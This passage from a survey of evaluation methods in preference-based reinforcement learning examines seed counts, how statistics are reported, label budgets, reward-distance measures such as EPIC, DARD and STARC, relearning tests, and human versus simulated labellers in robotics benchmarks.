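| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 5 Meta-World, 2 Robosuite (also a robot arm), 1 DeepMind Control | labels offline, training online | people, on other tasks | 100 per earlier task, 0 on the new one | 5 | learning curves; standard deviation for label accuracy | SAC |
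| Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 | 8 Meta-World | online | oracle and image-text model | 30,000 from both together | 5 | mean, interval not stated | none |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 6 Meta-World | online | vision-language model | 40 per 10,000 steps | 5 | mean, standard deviation | none |

The table has no column for null-reward controls because none of the nine studies reports one in its main experiments. Shin and colleagues' experiments show that such controls are practical.

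Seven of the nine studies use Meta-World, and six of those seven include Sweep Into, a task in which the arm pushes an object into a hole. Together the seven cover only 15 of Meta-World's 50 tasks. All four studies that use the DeepMind Control Suite include Walker-walk. Shared tasks make it easier to repeat earlier experiments, but methods developed and tested on the same few tasks may work less well on others.

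The most visible difference between the older and newer studies is whether they trained a reference agent on the true reward. All five studies up to 2025 did, but of the four from 2026, only Wang and colleagues did. The other three compare their method only with methods that also lack the true reward. Their results show which method performed best, but not how much performance it lost by learning from preferences.

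The sources of labels have changed too. Wu and colleagues use a vision-language model in place of teachers that read the true reward, which they call unrealistic. They still needed a simulated teacher for their ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time), because querying the large model was too expensive. To build it, they tested five vision-language models on pairs of moments from a demonstration of a task. When the moments were one to five frames apart, the models made no choice 76% of the time, and 62% of the choices they made were right. When the moments were more than 30 frames apart, the models made no choice 28% of the time and were otherwise almost always right. The simulated teacher reproduces these rates, using the gap in true reward in place of the gap in frames. Its pattern of errors is more realistic than that of B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which reverses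 easy and hard comparisons equally often.

### How many runs, and what the spread describes

Apart from Christiano and colleagues' single runs with human labels, the studies in the table use between 3 and 15 runs per condition. The three studies from 2021 to 2024 each used ten. Most of the five studies from 2025 and 2026 used five, as did three other 2026 studies from the first section: Kharyal and colleagues, Zhou and Biyik, and the study on video-based optimal transport. Newer studies in this sample tend to use fewer runs.

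The computation required probably limits how many seeds studies use. Wu and colleagues report that their method took about nine hours to reach a 30% success rate on a single task, Drawer Open, and that their experiments ran on eight data-centre processors. Studies also use fewer runs for secondary experiments. Cheng and colleagues ran their main comparison ten times but most of their ablations only five times, and Nabail and colleagues also ran their ablations five times.

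The most common measure of spread is the standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs differ. It does not directly show how precisely a study has measured the average, because that also depends on the number of runs. Only Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval. Nabail and colleagues print a standard error beside each score, but the score averages success over the whole of training, while the standard error covers only the last evaluation. On the Handle Press task, their method scores 93.4 with a standard error of 0.0, which means that the runs agreed closely at the end, not that the 93.4 is precise.

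Two of the nine studies report a significance test, and both use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the wins outweigh the losses by more than chance would explain. Nabail and colleagues apply it separately to each task with enough runs. Rajaram and colleagues apply it to 24 average scores, from six datasets at four rates of label error (0%, 10%, 20% and 40%). Their method beat Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley-Terry reward with a more powerful network, in 16 comparisons and lost in 8. The average lead was 5.5 points, and the p-value was 0.0065.

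That p-value is probably too small. The test treats the 24 comparisons as independent, but the four on each dataset share the same stored behaviour and many of the same labels. Averaging the scores over the four error rates, so that each dataset counts once, gives the method five wins and one loss. The average lead is still 5.5 points, but the p-value rises to about 0.06. The method may well be better, but results on six datasets are weak evidence for that.

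### What counts as a label

The feedback budgets in the table run from 50 labels to 80,000. Cheng and colleagues used the largest for a task in which a robot arm hammers in a nail and the simulated teacher gets 30% of its labels wrong. At the three to five seconds per label that Christiano and colleagues measured, one person would need between 67 and 111 hours to provide 80,000 labels. Cheng and colleagues also collected 100 labels from five students, who judged a one-legged robot's attempts at backflips. Those labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward almost 40% of the time, more often than in any of the simulated tests. Their method, RIME, still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

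Budgets can also change within a study. Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of labels on every task once the error rate reached 20%, and doubled it again for the hammering task at 30%. They report these changes, but their main learning curves therefore do not isolate the effect of errors. On Walker-walk with 30% errors, RIME reached a return of 741 with the doubled budget of 1,000 labels, but only 493 with 500 labels, the budget used at low error rates.

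Feedback budgets are also hard to compare because studies count labels differently. Choi and colleagues ask the teacher to place each new segment in a ranked list using a binary search. The teacher compares it with a segment in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Sorting 100 segments this way takes at most 573 comparisons, but the finished list implies an order for all 4,950 possible pairs, all of which the reward model can train on. If the teacher's judgements are consistent, 573 labels therefore provide far more training data than they would if each were spent on a separate pair.

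Wu and colleagues' teacher often declines to answer, and their budget includes those queries. On Drawer Open, their method needed 960 queries to reach 30% success, compared with 1,640 for RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model. Excluding refusals, the two methods used 676 and 729 labels. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from asking questions that the model could answer, rather than from learning more from each answer.

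Ghosh and colleagues use 30,000 labels in total, most of them cheap machine labels, and want to reduce the number that come from an oracle. They define an oracle as either a person or a large vision-language model, but do not say whether a person, a model or a script supplied the labels in their main experiments. Wang and colleagues accurately describe their method as needing no human feedback on a new task, but with three earlier tasks it has already used 300 human labels.

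The amount of behaviour each label covers also varies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole trajectories, Ghosh and colleagues compare segments of 50 steps, and Wu and colleagues compare single steps.

### One task and one baseline in two papers

These differences make it unsafe to compare scores from different rows of the table, even when the task and the method have the same names. For example, Ghosh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use PEBBLE as a baseline and test on Meta-World's Drawer Open. Ghosh and colleagues tried budgets between 1,000 and 30,000 labels and looked for the smallest that gave a success rate above 50%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE succeeded only 10.0% of the time at the end of training, although its labels came directly from the true reward.

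The two experiments differ in how often they collected feedback and in the inputs they used. Wu and colleagues collected 40 comparisons every 10,000 steps, or about 4,000 over a million steps. Ghosh and colleagues collected 128 pairs every 3,000 steps, about ten times the rate, until the feedback budget ran out. Ghosh and colleagues' agents received the robot's state directly, while Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on camera images. That difference alone can determine the result, as it did for PEBBLE in Metcalf and colleagues' tests.

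Wu and colleagues' method reached 86.4% on Drawer Open, and Ghosh and colleagues' method matched PEBBLE on the same task with 80% fewer oracle labels. These results do not show which method is better, because each team measured its gain against a different PEBBLE baseline.

Comparisons within one paper are safer, but they can still mix several causes. Wu and colleagues' agent starts with a rough reward written by the vision-language model and later alternates between its own policy and random actions to explore. PEBBLE had neither. In an ablation with simulated labels, removing both cut their agent's final success rate from 88% to 25%, so much of its lead over PEBBLE may come from better exploration rather than better use of preferences.

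## The case for testing the learned reward itself

A preference-trained agent's true return depends on how good the learned reward is and on how well the reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it. The standard test measures only the combined result. Some researchers would therefore test the learned reward separately, either by comparing it directly with the true reward or by training a new agent on it.

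*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways in which judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it can mislead. The policy can score badly because the algorithm failed to maximise a good reward, or score well because the test environment never exposes the faults of a bad one. Suppose a user prefers destination A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

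*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The preference-trained agent had a true return of 1,237 and the reference agent 3,447, a gap that a poor learned reward could also have produced. Under the learned reward, the preference-trained agent scored 191 and the reference agent 816. The learned reward therefore gave the better behaviour a higher score, but the algorithm had not found that behaviour. If the preference-trained agent had scored higher under the learned reward despite its low true return, the reward would have been at fault.

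### The EPIC distance

Researchers cannot measure the quality of a learned reward by subtracting it from the true reward at each step. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values but not how it ranks policies. Conversely, if a reward's values are all close to zero, they hardly differ from those of its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders.

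Another harmless change is potential-based shaping. It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second step, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two terms in $s_1$ cancel. Over an endless episode, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

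Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore both kinds of change. It takes three steps:

1. Remove the shaping from each reward, by replacing it with a standard ("canonical") version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

2. Evaluate both canonical rewards on the same sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute their Pearson correlation $\rho$.

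3. Turn the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In the first formula, $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ with a random action and an independently drawn random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. Subtracting $m(s)$ and adding the discounted $m(s')$ cancels any shaping potential at $s$ and $s'$, and the last term removes a constant. Correlation ignores scale, so the result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. It is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

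A small example has three rooms in a row, A, B and C. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The table gives two rewards for each combination of starting room and next room.

| From | $R_1$, to A | $R_1$, to B | $R_1$, to C | $R_2$, to A | $R_2$, to B | $R_2$, to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
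| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 | 0 |

$R_1$ gives 1 for every step that ends in C. $R_2$ is twice $R_1$ plus shaping with potentials of 0, 2 and 4, although it seems to describe a different task because it gives nothing for staying in C and 1 for moving from A to B. An agent that walks from A to C and stays there has a discounted return of 1 under $R_1$ and 2 under $R_2$. An agent that stops in B gets 0 under both, because under $R_2$ the discounted penalties for staying (0.5, then 0.25, and so on) cancel the 1 it received for reaching B. Starting from A, every policy's return is exactly twice as large under $R_2$, so both rewards rank the policies identically.

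Over the nine entries, the raw rewards have a correlation of 0.7, which would give a distance of 0.39. Canonical rewards remove the effect of shaping. Under $R_1$, the average reward for leaving any room is 1/3, so the canonical reward is 2/3 for a move into C and −1/3 for any other. Under $R_2$, the averages for leaving A, B and C are 5/3, −1/3 and −7/3, and the overall average is −1/3. The canonical reward for going from A to C is 4 − 7/6 − 5/3 + 1/6 = 4/3. The same calculation gives 4/3 for the other two moves into C and −2/3 for the remaining six. These values are twice the canonical values of $R_1$, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

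EPIC can also distinguish rewards that the standard test would treat as the same. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a grid of nine cells with a cliff along one side. When the agent always moves where it intends, both rewards have the same best policy. When it sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them detours away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but a test without slipping would show no difference.

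### What a given distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward $R$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward, and $K$ measures how well the sampled transitions cover the behaviour of the two best policies. $K = 1$ is perfect coverage, while $K = 10$ means a transition can be up to ten times as common under those policies as in the sample. The limit holds even if the environment's physics changes, provided the sample still covers the behaviour.

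The guarantee is weak at the distances that researchers usually report. If every reward is +1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. With perfect coverage, a distance of 0.1 limits the regret to 160, and a distance of 0.125 limits it to 200, a bound that every policy already meets.

The evidence for larger distances comes from experiments. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to a goal, and trained nine agents on each. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.19 (closer to zero is better). A reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069, and its agents averaged −5.57. A reward fitted directly to reward values had a distance of 0.036, and its agents averaged −5.47. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents averaged −27.3 and −30.7.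 The distances ranked all four rewards correctly, although the main difference was between the two good rewards and the two bad ones. Computing the distances was also much faster than training agents. In a simpler task, a rough estimate of EPIC took 17 seconds.

### What DARD and STARC changed

The table of rooms includes rewards for going straight from A to C, which the agent cannot do. EPIC is designed to evaluate such impossible transitions because they might be possible in another environment. This causes no trouble when a person has written both rewards. But a learned reward is a neural network that was never trained on an example of a robot jumping across a room, so its output for such a jump is arbitrary.

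*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which keeps most of EPIC's procedure but uses a model of the environment to draw the random next states, so nearly all the transitions it evaluates could really happen. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on a reward function fitted to reward values did at least as well there as agents trained on the true reward. EPIC nevertheless put the fitted function at a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, almost as far as an unrelated reward, while DARD put it at 0.03.

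In their other task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Measured by EPIC, a preference-learned reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the fitted one was (0.165 against 0.182), but agents trained on it returned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for agents trained on the fitted reward. The DARD distances, 0.064 for the preference-learned reward and 0.050 for the fitted one, ranked the two correctly. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly where all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in very small time steps and its reward is its distance from a goal. Some of the dense-reward tasks common in PbRL probably fit that description.

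Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which also ignores how a reward divides its value among the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose an action leads to room B or room C with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room and a reward of 2 for B and 0 for C have the same average, so they cannot change the ranking of policies, but EPIC and DARD count them as different. One version of STARC starts with

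$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is drawn from the action's real outcomes and $V$ is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as random actions. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

For environments with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. EPIC doesn't give such bounds. Its regret bound grows with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies have nearly the same return. But EPIC's bound covers multiple environments, while a STARC distance applies to only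 one.

One experiment compared the distances with regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards, generated in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. STARC was harder to estimate in the continuous Reacher task. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0 but was estimated at 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates were in the right order, but the value of 0.90 did not show that the true reward and its shaped copy were equivalent.

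### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Another way to test a learned reward is to train a new agent on it from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* freezes the reward at the end of the original agent's training, trains a new agent on it, and compares the two agents' true returns. It calls the original agent, which trained while the reward was still changing, the sampler, and the new one the relearner.

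Their main experiment used HalfCheetah and 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step segments. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Samplers that trained longer reached higher true returns, but relearners trained on their rewards reached lower ones. A researcher choosing a setting by the standard test would therefore have picked the one whose rewards were worst for training a new agent.

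The researchers suggest that a sampler trained for 8 million steps soon ran well, so most of the labelled segments showed good running. The reward model therefore had few examples of the stages between bad and good behaviour, which a new agent has to pass through. With 1 million steps, the labels covered the whole range. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and longer training did not cause the same harm in a simple grid world.

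They found a different cause in another grid world, a 20-by-20 square divided in half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward in the inner half, and samplers rarely left it. With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a return near zero. The model had wrongly assigned high rewards to cells in the outer half, where it had few labels. When the researchers averaged five reward models to reduce such chance errors, the relearner did at least as well as its sampler in all 20 seeds.

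The paper plots these returns without giving them as numbers, but the PointMaze experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. For the two rewards inferred from demonstrations, the agents that trained alongside the reward returned −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the reference agents. New agents trained on the finished rewards returned −27.3 and −30.7. New agents trained on the reward learned from preferences did well, even after the researchers moved the wall.

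Whether a relearning failure matters depends on what the reward is for. Someone who needs a policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. *Fragility* accepts this but argues that such a method should be described as learning a policy, not a reward. The finished reward matters to anyone who later wants to train a different robot or use a better algorithm. Offline PbRL always trains its agent on a finished reward, so the true return in offline studies already reflects part of what relearning tests.

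### Accurate labels and low returns

Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward can predict labels for new pairs very well, which is Zhou and Biyik's test, and still lead to bad behaviour. They generated 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with random ones in six proportions, and labelled every possible pair by its true reward, which gave 52,326 preferences. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained agents on it for a million steps with three seeds per task. The tasks were Reacher, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the preference-trained agent's result first and the reference agent's second.

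| Task | Test accuracy | Return under the learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

On all three tasks, the preference-trained agent scored higher than the reference agent under the learned reward but far lower under the true reward. The algorithm had optimized the learned rewards successfully, but those rewards were wrong. Three seeds is a small sample, but a fall in success from 97% to 1% is hard to attribute to chance.

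Tien and colleagues trace the failures to causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of a preference instead of the cause itself. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from in front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth rather than a smaller absolute distance. The agent therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the signed distance is negative. In the Reacher data, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. The Reacher agents improved greatly when the researchers removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds.

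Adding more preferences did not reliably improve the true return. In Reacher, going from 780 to 52,326 preferences raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the feeding task, the same increase raised the return from −153.0 to −27.4, still far below the reference agent's. The model also had less to learn from than 52,326 independent comparisons would provide, because all the preferences compare the same 324 trajectories.

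Skalse and colleagues explain that a test set cannot show whether a learned reward is good enough to maximise, because its accuracy holds for the kind of behaviour in the test set, and an agent that maximises the reward will move on to other behaviour. Suppose a robot can stand in any of 1,000 places, equally common in the data. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward is the same except in one corner, where it is 2. Only about 0.2% of random pairs of places involve that corner, so the learned reward is right on at least 99.8% of comparisons. But an agent that maximises it will go to the corner and stay there, and its true return will be zero.

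### Objections to reward distances

Reward distances have a similar weakness, because they depend on which states the researcher samples. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to compare reward networks of two sizes. The larger network was closer to the true reward on states from the labelled data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states that agents reached while maximising the learned rewards (0.707 against 0.598). The same reversal occurred between a reward learned from noisy labels and one learned from perfect labels. Sampling the states that the trained agent visits would avoid the problem, but the researcher would first have to train the agent, which EPIC was meant to make unnecessary.

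Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true PointMaze reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on states from random actions and almost zero on states from an expert, yet agents trained on it had a return of −30.4. A mixture of random and expert behaviour reached the spot and raised the distance to 0.397. They recommend such mixtures and point out that the standard test also reveals only the faults its agents encounter. However, someone testing a learned reward does not know where its faults are, as the researchers did with Mirage.

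Distances may also fail to predict return. In Wulfe and colleagues' Reacher experiment, an increase in DARD distance from 0.031 to 0.050 made no clear difference to the agents' return, while an increase from 0.050 to 0.064 lowered it by about 50 points. In the simple grid world of the Fragility study, the EPIC distance got worse after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but relearners did as well as before. A distance can rank rewards roughly, but researchers still have to train an agent to find out how much return it will lose.

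Researchers still use EPIC, for optimisation as well as evaluation. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) and *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) both include it in their objectives. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) use it alongside return to evaluate rewards from a vision-language model, which measures how closely a camera image matches a description of the goal. Fine-tuning the model on regularities of the task, such as symmetry, reduced the EPIC distance between its reward and the true reward on all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 in the best case and from 0.34 to 0.31 in the worst.

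Koussios and colleagues left out a humanoid robot task that earlier work had used, because it has no well-defined true reward. EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a reward to compare with, so they are no more applicable than the standard test to the tasks PbRL was developed for. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute for the true reward on a large set of human labels. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But using this bound requires first establishing that the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward.

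They also suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be right. That works only if the methods make different mistakes. Several reward models trained on Tien and colleagues' feeding data could agree closely and all lead the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

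## The case for human labels and human judgement

The standard test with a simulated teacher uses the true reward both to label the clips and to score the agent. A high score shows that the method can recover an already written reward from a teacher that applies it to every clip. It does not show that people's preferences follow such a reward, or that people can see the relevant differences in a short video. Wu and colleagues object that such a teacher contradicts the purpose of PbRL. On this view, researchers should train agents on people's labels, and people should judge the behaviour where no reward exists.

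### Fifty people for every comparison

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested PEBBLE with REED's additional training of the reward model. The tasks were standing, walking and running with the DeepMind Control Suite's two-legged walker. For each task, they trained agents on an oracle's labels, on human labels and, for reference, on the true reward, with ten seeds each.

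Training lasted 500,000 steps. In each of ten feedback rounds, the last at step 190,000, the researchers sent 200 pairs of clips to a crowdsourcing platform, where 50 people judged each pair. The participants read a description of the task and chose the first clip, the second, a tie or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs for which most people could not tell (at most 27 in a round). Each run then used 100 of the remaining pairs from each round, or 1,000 in total. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements, an average of 138 each.

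Labels decided by a majority of 50 people are more consistent than labels from the single user a real system might have. The ten runs on human labels also each drew their 100 pairs from the same pool. Any two runs shared at least half their labels on average, so the ten runs are not independent repetitions of the labelling.

The table gives the normalised return, averaged over each stretch of training as in the REED study.

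| Task | Human labels, to step 190,000 | Oracle labels, to step 190,000 | Human labels, afterwards | Oracle labels, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labels were still being collected, the oracle was a good proxy for people, with scores differing by at most 0.02. After the last round of labels, the agents trained on oracle labels scored higher than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, and the gap was largest on standing, the easiest task. The later period matters more to users because they get the finished agent.

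The first round allows a cleaner comparison, because the crowd and the oracle labelled the same clips. After 20,000 further steps, agents trained on human labels did better on every task (0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, 1.01 against 0.96 for running). Yet the crowd's label matched the oracle's on only 71%, 75% and 58% of pairs. Some mismatches were pairs that the crowd called ties, a label the oracle never gave. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties explain the better early results. Most early clips show aimless movement, so many pairs have no clear winner. Ties may have helped B-Pref's Equal teacher on one task for the same reason.

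The later gap is harder to explain. The researchers think that people struggle to tell clips apart once the robot is close to the target behaviour. If so, agreement between participants should not have risen during training, but it did. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Perhaps the participants agreed on what good standing looks like, but their standard differed from the benchmark's reward, which would explain part of the gap. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it scores every agent by the benchmark's reward.

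Keeping only the labels that people agreed on did not help much either. With first-round labels, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. On running they scored slightly higher, 1.08 against 1.01.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated labels to develop methods and test their parts, but warn that findings about final performance may not hold when people provide the labels. The first conclusion goes further than their experiment supports, because developing a method means choosing between alternatives and they trained only one method.

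### Does the order of methods survive?

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on that point in *Uni-RLHF*. They published crowd-labelled datasets for about 30 tasks, most with 2,000 labelled pairs, and trained offline agents on both crowd and simulated labels. About 100 paid workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics provided the crowd labels. The researchers showed them five worked examples per task and discarded labels from workers who did badly on pairs that experts had also labelled. In a trial on a driving task, these steps raised the crowd's agreement with the experts to 98%.

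The workers also had detailed instructions. For the two-legged walker, they were to prefer a robot that walked normally over one about to fall, even if the second had travelled further, and otherwise to choose the one that had travelled further. For driving, they applied a ranked list of rules that included a speed difference of 3 metres per second. The datasets are therefore much better evidence of how well people can apply a written standard to video than of what they would prefer without instructions.

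Yuan and colleagues fitted the reward with either a simple network or a transformer, a more powerful model that takes a segment's history into account. They combined each with three offline learning algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over the datasets in each group, with the simple network's score first and the transformer's second.

| Datasets | Algorithm | Simulated labels | Crowd labels | Same winner? |
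|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo locomotion | IQL | 73.7 / 69.9 | 73.3 / 69.1 | yes |
| | CQL | 50.9 / 52.1 | 50.1 / 55.7 | yes |
| | TD3BC | 74.8 / 63.3 | 51.9 / 71.8 | no |
| AntMaze | IQL | 58.9 / 57.7 | 55.9 / 56.1 | no |
| | CQL | 29.3 / 45.6 | 37.1 / 50.1 | yes |
| | TD3BC | 28.4 / 21.6 | 23.8 / 25.4 | no |
| Adroit hand | IQL | 53.5 / 55.4 | 49.3 / 54.1 | yes |
| | CQL | 42.4 / 41.6 | 40.2 / 42.2 | no |
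| | TD3BC | 2.6 / 5.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 | yes |

The simple network wins five of the nine comparisons with simulated labels, but the transformer wins eight with crowd labels. The winner is the same under both kinds of label in five comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, each score is based on only three seeds, and several of the reversals involve differences of one or two points. The large reversal, for TD3BC on locomotion, comes partly from unstable training. On one walker dataset, the simple network averaged 74.5 with crowd labels, with a standard deviation of 59.1. These results give reason to doubt that rankings from simulated labels carry over to human labels, but they don't establish how often the rankings fail to do so.

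A smaller study raises the same doubt about ways of choosing queries. Shin and colleagues recruited six people, each of whom labelled 100 pairs to teach an agent the goal of a medium-sized maze. Training on 15 of the pooled labels gave a score of 122.6 when they were chosen where the reward models disagreed most, and 122.5 when they were chosen at random. Training on the true reward gave 134.6. When the researchers used each person's labels separately, random choice averaged slightly higher, at 119.8 against 117.3.

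In their simulated experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement scored 86.4 and choosing them at random scored 71.6, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the reference agent 100. With human labels, both methods scored about 87. Shin and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to the small pool, since 600 answered pairs offer fewer informative ones than a full dataset. That may explain why choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random, but not why randomly chosen pairs worked so much better with human labels than with simulated ones, because a larger pool does not improve a random draw. That difference might be due to chance, since each result comes from three seeds.

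### Judging the decision instead of the reward

People may also follow a different rule from the one that simulated teachers use. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how well the agent acted in each segment, given the situation it started in. They measure this by the segment's regret. (The regret in the last section belonged to a learned reward and the policy trained on it. This one belongs to a single segment.) Write $V^*(s)$ for the best return an agent can still get from state $s$. Where actions have certain outcomes,

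$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

A segment has a regret of 0 if every action in it was the best available, and any mistake makes the regret positive. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a preference, with the negated regret in place of the summed reward.

One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip 1, the car starts out safe and steers towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In clip 2, the car starts on course for a crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash, −5 for a scrape and 0 for everything else.

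| | Best return from the start | Reward in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Clip 2, escape with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that sums rewards prefers clip 1, because the crash falls outside it. A teacher that judges by regret prefers clip 2, as most people presumably would. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a milder case, in which each step has a reward of −1. Two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so an oracle labels them a tie, but their regrets are 0 and 4.

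Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards explained as sums of money, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The regret formula predicted these preferences with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward formula and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to assigning the actual answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, taken as a geometric average. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

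The advantage was clearer with small training sets. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, rewards learned under the regret formula led to near-optimal policies more often than those learned under the summed-reward formula, but with about 180 or more labels, both formulas always did. The comparison included a second batch of labels that the researchers had collected specifically to help summed reward. Without that batch, the summed-reward policies did worse than random movement.

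For simulated teachers, the finding matters more than an error rate would, because more labels can average out random mistakes but can't correct a rule that differs systematically from the one people use. All six of B-Pref's teachers start from summed reward, and adding random mistakes doesn't make them judge the quality of decisions. The finding also matters for the learner. Regret adds up how far each action fell short of the best one, and a learner that assumes summed reward will fit that per-step shortfall and treat it as the reward.

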